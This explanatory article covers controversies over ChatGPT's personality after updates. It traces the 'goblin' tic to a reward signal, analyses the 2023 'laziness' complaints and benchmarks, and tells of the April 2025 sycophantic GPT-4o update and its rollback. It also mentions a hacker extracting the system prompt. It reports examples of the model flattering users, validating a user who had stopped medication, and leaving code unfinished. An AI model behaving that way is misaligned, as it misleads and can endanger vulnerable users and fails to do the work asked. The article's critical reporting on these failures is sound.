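# Public controversies over ChatGPT's personality after model updates

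## What gives ChatGPT a personality, and how does an update change it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. A billion people use it every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Large numbers of users have protested three times that an update had changed how it behaves towards them. In late 2023 they found it lazy because it cut answers short or handed the work back. In April 2025 it began to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August 2025 a new model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o, and many users found it cold.

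All these complaints concern ChatGPT's personality, meaning the usual tone, warmth and length of its answers, how readily it agrees with users, and how willing it is to do a task in full. Most of this personality comes from training, which happens in stages over months. Some comes from hidden instructions that OpenAI can edit in an evening, and some from settings that users control. An update can change any of these, and the effect may look the same to anyone outside OpenAI.

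### How training forms the manner

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of making one, called pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are largely random early in training, but later "right", "around" and "back" all become likely. Since several continuations are plausible, the model chooses among them partly by chance, and the same question can bring different answers on different days. One odd reply is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI has changed anything.

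Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has no settled personality. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in a quiz book. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the flattery episode, is the fullest public account of how the company does this.

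Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The model also picks up the style of these responses, such as a brisk tone or a tendency to open with a compliment, whether or not anyone intended it.

OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model's weights to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several scores, called reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published principles, and whether users like it. OpenAI concedes that every signal "has its quirks". How the signals are weighted matters as much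 as the signals themselves, since a heavily weighted signal can outweigh a lightly weighted one.

OpenAI has traced one such quirk, ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, further than any other change of style. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff who looked into its verbal tics found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Mentions of these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several ready-made personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly eighty times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

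The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style. When the company compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words such as "goblin", the signal scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody had meant to reward the words, but they happened to occur in the sort of playful sentence that the signal scored highly.

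OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward made the tic more common, some of the model's answers were then reused for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made the tic more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI was investigating itself, and the spread from Nerdy to other answers is inferred from the parallel increases. But it is hard to explain any other way why the goblins were concentrated in such a small part of the product. Rewarding a style in one setting can therefore change how a model writes in every setting.

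### What OpenAI can change overnight

The Nerdy instructions were a system prompt, which is hidden text that ChatGPT places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The Nerdy prompt instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Ordinary conversations have a system prompt too, and editing it doesn't change the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 22 January 2026 the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing only the system prompt.

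How quickly OpenAI can change ChatGPT's personality depends on the method. Late on the Sunday after the flattering update of April 2025, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began rolling back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A lasting change to the model's own tendencies requires new post-training and another round of tests.

A prompt can suppress a trained habit without removing it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblin references, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that discouraged them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for anyone who wanted the goblins back. For the longer term, it removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

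OpenAI can also quickly change how long some models work through a problem before they answer. In January 2026, it shortened this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on some settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened the "Extended" setting, which was meant for people who wanted the model to think for longer. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, more than three weeks later. Since GPT-5, ChatGPT has also had a router, which decides which model answers a given message, and OpenAI can redirect messages without retraining a model.

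Users also shape ChatGPT's personality. They can choose a base style, turn warmth and emoji up or down, and write custom instructions for every conversation. A memory feature carries details from old conversations into new ones. Two people using the same model at the same time may therefore get responses in noticeably different styles, which is one reason it is hard to settle arguments about whether ChatGPT has changed by comparing screenshots.

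### The written target

OpenAI has published a description of the behaviour it wants from its models, called the Model Spec, since 2024. The overall aim of the *Model Spec* (2025) in force that October is for models to be useful, safe and in line with what users and developers need. The document consists mostly of rules and defaults. A few rules hold whatever a user asks for. Defaults apply when nobody has expressed a preference, and some are easier to override than others. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model may adjust tone and style to fit the context, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction. Under the Model Spec, models should also avoid sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their interests.

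An earlier version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a default style of "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

The Model Spec is what OpenAI calls a target for ChatGPT's behaviour, usually written up to three months ahead, so it may not match how ChatGPT behaves now. Training may lag behind the text or contradict it, and no training covers every situation users will bring. The document also leaves out much of the product, including memory and custom instructions. It can still help users tell whether a behaviour is accidental or intended. Flattery, for example, is a fault by OpenAI's own standard, but finding out whether a particular version flatters users requires testing.

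### Capability and behaviour

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a week of dinner recipes, and it writes out Monday's and Tuesday's, then suggests that the user carry on in the same way. When the user replies that they need all seven, it writes the other five. The model was capable of writing all seven from the start, so the problem was its behaviour (what it does with a given prompt) rather than its capability (what it can do with the right prompt).

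The distinction comes from AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, they argue, which takes months for the largest models and which companies do not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and regular, and it can bring a capability out or suppress it. One should therefore expect behaviour to vary a good deal between versions while capabilities stay largely the same. (The line is a little less clean than that. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so an existing model can acquire new knowledge too.)

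Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a 2023 study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. One test asked whether a number was prime, and all 500 numbers in it were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51.1%, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, and many readers took this as proof of decline. Narayanan and Kapoor then ran the models on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", and in most cases neither carried out the calculation. GPT-4 was bad at this task in both months, and only its usual guess had changed.

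This means the prime-number test is not evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Users can still find that their work no longer comes out right, however. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that people build prompts and routines around a model's behavior, and that these routines may fail when the behavior changes. If users no longer know how to get the model to do something, they have in practice lost that capability.

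### One name, many models

ChatGPT is a product, and the model inside it changes. Most people use the default model, which answers unless they choose another. Sometimes OpenAI replaces the default with a model of a different name, as it did with GPT-5 in August 2025. Often it revises the model and keeps the name. Between May 2024 and the beginning of May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, so people who used GPT-4o throughout that year talked with a series of models. For example, the January 2025 version used more emoji, and the March version used slightly fewer.

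One name can even cover two models at once. In August 2026 OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and released the result only in ordinary chat, while Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode continued to use the unchanged version. The default model also depends on the user's plan. From October 2026, subscribers on the main paid plans got GPT-6 Sol and people on the Free and Go plans got the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* reported that the paid plans began to move to GPT-6.2 on 23 November, while Free and Go stayed on GPT-6 Luna. Paying users could still pick the older GPT-6 from a menu, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

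Software developers have more control than ChatGPT users over which model they use. They reach OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and can often choose a dated version, or snapshot, whose behaviour is meant to stay the same. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but the August and November 2024 snapshots are due to remain in the API until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule for developers. The company promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, and at least three months' for specialised variants such as those tuned for chat.

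The snapshots may differ from the models people used in ChatGPT. When OpenAI improved GPT-4o in March 2025, it released the new version in ChatGPT and in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said that a dated model would get the improvements some weeks later. The current equivalent, "chat-latest", changes whenever ChatGPT's model for paying users changes, and OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends other models for finished products. A researcher who tests a dated GPT-4o may be testing a different version from the one users were complaining about.

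### What goes into an update

An update to ChatGPT's model usually combines several changes. OpenAI says its staff test many minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model. These tests cannot show the combined effect, so several adjustments that each make answers slightly more agreeable could add up to a change that none of the tests would have revealed. OpenAI gave an early explanation of this kind for the April 2025 update. There may also be no single adjustment that can be removed afterwards to fix the problem.

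Chance also affects a model's personality. An OpenAI developer known as "Roon" on X has explained that personality can shift with every training run, even if the data stay the same, because the training process, including reinforcement learning, has random elements. According to The Decoder's account of those remarks in *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, it is nearly impossible to produce the same personality twice. James Betker had made nearly the opposite claim in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After almost a year of training models at OpenAI, he was struck by how similar they turned out, and wrote that models converge when given the same data and enough training.

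The two views may not be so opposed. Betker was writing about how closely models approximate a dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from answers it wrote itself. A phrase that happens to appear early and score well can become a habit in one training run but not in another. Two runs could therefore produce models that match on nearly everything one would think to measure but differ in small mannerisms that daily users notice at once. If Roon is right, OpenAI can restore an old personality by redeploying the old weights, but it cannot count on training a new model to have the same one.

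In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks a candidate model goes through before release. Offline evaluations test it on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In what staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with it at length and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mainly test whether a malicious user could do direct harm with it, but also cover its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tests its most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to break their safeguards. In the final check, an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

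Differences in personality between models are hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, writing about the deliberate shaping of a model's manner in Interconnects' *Character training*, thinks users are very far from having clear ways to measure them. He also thinks Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, would not come close to capturing them. When OpenAI released a new GPT-4o in August 2024, it said users tended to prefer the new version. The company wrote that it would have liked to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem.

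## Did GPT-4 become lazy in late 2023?

On 28 November 2023, Rohit Krishnan complained on X that GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had become "lazy and incompetent". When he asked for a table, he got only the first three lines. When he asked ChatGPT to convert a file, it replied that the file was too long. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* collected this and similar complaints from the same days. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the game Pong and received code with placeholders and to-do notes in place of parts of the program. ChatGPT kept leaving these gaps after he told it to stop.

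Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, came closest to a controlled comparison. In November he repeated a series of analyses he had run in July with Code Interpreter, a feature that lets ChatGPT write and run programs. GPT-4 "still knows what to do, but keeps telling me to do the work", he wrote. Work that had taken one step now took many. Mollick called his testing anecdotal, and it covered only one person's series of tasks.

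People had been saying since the summer that GPT-4 was getting worse, but the word "lazy" caught on around the end of November. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* dates the first refusals that users noticed to after Thanksgiving (23 November). *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reports numerous threads on Reddit and posts on OpenAI's developer forum by 12 December. Some users also objected to the tone, because ChatGPT had told them they were perfectly able to do the work themselves.

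Users called ChatGPT "lazy" for several different faults, which probably did not all have the same cause. One Reddit user asked for three or four sentences at most and got ten, Nagpaul (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* Others said that ChatGPT denied being able to browse the web until they insisted that it could.

### OpenAI's replies

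OpenAI answered on 8 December through ChatGPT's official X account, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional," it wrote, adding that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, OpenAI said it did not think the model had somehow changed itself since 11 November. It added that differences in behaviour can be subtle, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice if only some prompts had got worse.

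OpenAI's statement rules out an update between 11 November and 8 December, but the update of 11 November could still explain the complaints. It came 17 days before Krishnan's post, and Mollick's comparison, from July to late November, spans it. The statement also doesn't rule out a change to the system prompt. Mollick had wondered about this because ChatGPT's mobile app used a different prompt that made answers shorter.

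Griffin noted that OpenAI never said whether it believed the complaints. Some later reports overstated what OpenAI had admitted in the posts. For example, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be 'much less lazy' in future* stated that OpenAI had revealed a deterioration after an update.

In the same series of posts, OpenAI wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process". Much as Roon did later, it said that training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different personalities, and even different political bias. Nagpaul's Fortune article credits this remark to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which is almost certainly a mistake. CIO Dive attributes it to the official ChatGPT account, and The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* also treats it as a company statement. Nagpaul also credits Altman with the sentence about 11 November,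 which certainly appeared under the ChatGPT account's name.

On 9 December the account added that OpenAI uses offline evaluations and A/B tests to judge whether a new model is an improvement "for real users". A model can do better on average in these tests and still do worse on one kind of task, such as writing a long program.

### The dispute of the previous summer

James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told CIO Dive that the reports of laziness were comparable to changes he and two colleagues had already measured. Their study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is the comparison of March and June models that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised.

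The result that made the study famous came from its first version, which asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to testing only primes, and a revised version of the study added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The fall from 84% to 51.1% comes from this mixed test, although *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* describes it as a test on primes alone. The June model called almost every number composite, so it was right about half the time.

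On the revised figures, both sides were partly right. If the March model still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall score means that it also recognised about 70% of the composites. Yet it nearly always failed on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, probably because they chose different numbers. According to AI as Normal Technology, they multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any result with a factor below 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model caught many of these easy cases by working through the steps. For instance, it rejected 16450 because the number is even. On hard cases, it listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without testing them.

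The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, but by June the model had stopped writing out the steps. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and fewer than four in June, about the length of a bare "Yes" or "No". Asking for the steps had raised the March model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84%, but it made practically no difference to the June model's.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second task, counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The average answer shrank from 2,163 characters to 10, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June model left out the steps on the prime-number task, but thought it mattered little, since the March model had only appeared to check the divisors. The omission is still the closest thing in the study to what users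 later called laziness, because the model no longer showed its working when asked.

In Chen and colleagues' coding test, GPT-4 got better at solving the problems between March and June but worse at following the instruction to write only code. The researchers gave it 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and submitted its answers unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June model had put formatting marks around its code, which make it look tidy in a chat window but stop it from running as a program. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March.

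In another test, GPT-4 had to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, and the share of correct answers fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June model used the brackets but capitalised the word.

Some results improved sharply. When GPT-4 had to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the share of exact answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The study therefore doesn't show a general decline. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Matei Zaharia, one of its authors, had confirmed that he and his colleagues were not accusing OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose. The study also provides no direct evidence about November, because OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, by then.

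It did establish that GPT-4's behaviour could change greatly within three months, and that users had no good way to find out how. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded to the criticism that summer by keeping the March version available to developers until at least the summer of 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but said that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here". He argued that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

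### The winter break hypothesis

A stranger explanation circulated in December: the model might have learned from its training text that people slow down at the end of the year and put off large projects until January. Science Times (2023) quotes a ChatGPT user, Mike Swoopskee, suggesting this.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea through the API. He repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December. In a copy of his results kept by Willison, the average length was 4,298 for the 477 May answers and 4,086 for the 477 December answers, about 5% less. Lynch's t-test found that if the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in four million tries.

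Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the reported difference in answer length using 240 answers. He also found that the lengths did not follow a bell curve, and argued that this made the t-test invalid. He found no significant difference when he ran a test suited to such data, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*.

The failure to reproduce the result is the stronger objection, because a t-test usually works well enough on lengths that don't follow a bell curve when each group has several hundred answers. If the month really had the effect Lynch measured, 240 answers for each month would have revealed it about 19 times in 20. Other users had trouble reproducing it too. Zaharia told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May, but that the difference was small and "could well just be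 due to chance".

Even if the effect were real, it would explain little. Lynch measured the length of answers, and an answer can be 5% shorter without leaving anything out, unlike a table that stops after three rows. The complaints also began in November and continued into the new year. OpenAI denied that its models were doing less work because of the holidays, and Tom's Guide noted that they did not recover in January.

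### Counting the gaps in code

Programmers could check for laziness more directly, because they could see whether code had been left out. In December 2023, Paul Gauthier, developer of the AI code-editing tool aider, built a test to provoke and count lazy answers.

aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains the method. Gauthier searched nine popular Python projects for long functions that sat inside a larger block of code, and found 89 that a model could move out of the block almost unchanged. The job is close to cutting and pasting. It takes little skill, but the model has to write out a great deal of code. A checking program then compares the size of the new function with the old one, to catch any that the model has shortened.

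The November version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of these tasks. On 12 of the 89, it wrote a comment such as "include original method body" in place of the code. About 60 failures had no such comment, so the overall score is only a rough measure of laziness. Gauthier reports that a model's edits often fail for other reasons, such as misquoting the lines to be replaced.

Gauthier then had GPT-4 Turbo write its changes as a "unified diff", a standard format that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The score rose to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. He suspects that because programs usually read this format, it discourages the model from leaving informal notes for a human. Whatever the reason, GPT-4 Turbo could already write more of the missing code, and the form of the request affected whether it did.

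Semafor had written that ChatGPT "definitely works better" if users say that they have no hands, one of several popular remedies. Gauthier tried a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had been traumatised by incomplete code, but it lowered the scores in both formats.

His test is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become lazier. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 26% with the old format and 59% with the new one, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 20% and 61%. More than a quarter of the files were too long for the June model to read, so it could not have scored above 72%. It may therefore have done better than GPT-4 Turbo on the files it could read, though those were shorter and so easier. Gauthier had chosen this kind of task because it brought out the problem. On his older set of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three, so it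 left code out mostly when there was a lot to write.

### The fixes of early 2024

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo to developers, intended to reduce cases of "laziness", in which the model doesn't complete a task. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the new version completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. OpenAI didn't publish figures or explain the cause of the problem, and The Decoder remarked that it gave no details of what it had fixed. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether or when ChatGPT users would get the new version.

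Gauthier immediately ran his test on the January GPT-4 Turbo model. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it beat the November model with the older editing format but did worse with unified diffs, the format that got the best results from both. On aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which lists later results from the same 89 tasks, the November model completed 50.6% correctly and the January model 33.7%.

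I would not read too much into that 17-point gap. The November model had scored 61% in December, so the published figure for the same model changed by ten points. The score also still mixes laziness with other kinds of failure.

This evidence is too uncertain to show that the fix made things worse, but it gives no sign that the fix worked on long edits. OpenAI may have meant the fix for other tasks.

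Altman followed on 4 February with a post on X, joking that GPT-4 had made a slow start on its new year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy". He gave no measurements either, and Tom's Guide could not tell what OpenAI had done. The post shows that Altman thought there had been a problem that lasted into the new year. It is unknown whether ChatGPT's answers became more complete that week, because neither OpenAI nor Gauthier published a before-and-after test of ChatGPT itself.

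Developers were still seeing the problem in April, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision. It scored 34% on Gauthier's test, and aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". The leaderboard doesn't show such a margin, since the January model's score is practically the same.

Later models did better. GPT-4o completed 62.9% of the tasks, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1%. Both used a different editing format from the GPT-4 Turbo models, so the comparison is rough.

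### What might have caused it

OpenAI never published a cause. In its December posts, it suggested that the change came from chance variation between training runs, which fits its statement that nobody had intended it. But chance could explain any difference between two models, so the laziness is not much evidence for this explanation. To test it, OpenAI would have to train the same model several times and compare the results, and it has released no such comparison for GPT-4 Turbo.

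Many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 lazier to save money. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and in November OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers because its systems were overloaded. Louise Matsakis of Semafor pointed out that a lazier chatbot costs OpenAI less and puts less strain on its computers. That gives the company a motive but doesn't show that it acted on it. Gauthier also found lazy answers in the API, where OpenAI earns less from shorter answers because developers pay by the amount of text.

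In a subtler version of the theory, OpenAI didn't intend to shorten answers. GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than the original GPT-4, and The Decoder mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had made it by distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and that some ability was lost in the process. This would be compatible with OpenAI's denial, but it fits poorly with Gauthier's finding that changing the format brought back much of the missing code.

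Krishnan blamed safety training. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions had shrunk from more than 600 characters in March 2023 to about 140 in June, partly because it refused more of the questions and explained its refusals less. But it is hard to see how this change would make GPT-4 leave gaps in the code for a game of Pong.

Perhaps people were noticing more faults. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, had suggested in July that this happens with heavy use, and Willison thought much the same. Once "lazy" was a popular complaint, people who got one short answer could put it down to laziness, which probably helped the complaint spread. Noticing more faults doesn't explain the gaps Gauthier counted, but the older GPT-4 scored about the same on his test, so some of those gaps may not have been new.

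The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's training favoured short answers. If the people or programs that rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers preferred brief ones, reinforcement learning would have made brief answers more common, even when a user needed the whole table. Users' reactions may also have contributed, since OpenAI said that it used A/B tests to decide which models to release. But this is conjecture, because the company has never said that users or raters preferred shorter answers, or that their approval was related to the laziness. In May 2025, after the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI explained in detail for the first time how users' reactions had contributed to a fault in the chatbot's personality.

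## How did a flattering update reach every user in April 2025?

The flattering update was the third revision of GPT-4o that OpenAI listed in its 2025 release notes. The first, on 29 January, improved the model's work with images, mathematics and science. OpenAI said the model was also "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji, perhaps especially when users typed emoji themselves. OpenAI said the second, on 27 March, made GPT-4o feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". It promised that the model would write cleaner code and follow detailed instructions more closely, and reported that early testers thought it was better at understanding what they implied.

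Users were already complaining about ChatGPT's flattery before the third revision arrived. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* connects the complaints to the March update and describes Reddit threads, some with thousands of upvotes, in which people found GPT-4o relentlessly cheerful and unwilling to challenge even their worst ideas. On 18 April, a week before the update that made the subject famous, Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces his post.

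### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the release note, OpenAI wrote that it had improved when GPT-4o saves memories and how well it solves scientific and technical problems. It also described "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, meant to make it more proactive and better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". OpenAI told users nothing else about the new personality. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted on 26 April that, as usual, OpenAI had not published an official changelog.

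OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". When a user told him that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man-like lately", he answered, "Yeah it glazes too much", and promised a fix. ("Glazing" is slang for excessive praise.) NDTV's *OpenAI's Sam Altman admits ChatGPT has become annoying, too sycophant-y* quotes the exchange, and PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates Altman's reply to 25 April. The new version was at most a day old then, so "lately" probably referred at least partly to the March version.

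Over that weekend, people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A Reddit user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". Willison (2025) quoted part of the reply, in which ChatGPT called the plan genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and said he then felt like Mark Twain.

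Not everyone disliked the update at first. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Goldman (2025) recalls asking for feedback on an outline and being told that her material was "a game-changer" and that she had "great instincts". The praise made her feel good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

Other replies were more worrying. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). When another user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, 2025). A 27 April post included in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back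 update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) called the update the most misaligned model anyone had released.

People tend to post the most absurd replies they get, and a screenshot may leave out custom instructions or earlier messages that encouraged the model, so these examples can't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. OpenAI did confirm that the model had changed. On 2 May, it wrote that the update's effects went beyond flattery and that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

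On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though some parts of it were very good. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal both versions, which Willison (2025) compared in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

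This made a single careless sentence look like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, encouraged that reading when he wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had "found an antidote". Willison believed it too, but later added a correction after OpenAI confirmed that the sentence about the user's vibe was not the cause. Other observers reported that the sentence had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was meant to restrain the model until OpenAI could replace it.

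On Monday 28 April, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company began restoring the previous version gradually to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

### The decision to release

Two accounts explain how the update got through OpenAI's checks. OpenAI published its own on 2 May, and the New York Times published an investigation in November 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the investigation. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

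Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI A/B tested these on some of its users. Staff came to call the best performer HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, which had become an important measure of success for the product team.

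Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a vibe check. A member told the reporters that the team had found HH "off". The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's behavioural evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it ran before a release measured sycophancy, so no test could have backed the team up. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who come to rely on a model emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had plainly said it had no test for sycophancy. He hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec, which already included avoiding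 sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the omission astonished some experts because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Its questions were public, but they mostly check whether a model adopts opinions the user has stated, and much of what people objected to in HH was praise. A model could pass such a test and still call a soggy cereal cafe promising, so OpenAI would probably have needed a broader one.

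In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite its good metrics, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, a decision it described in the post as "the wrong call".

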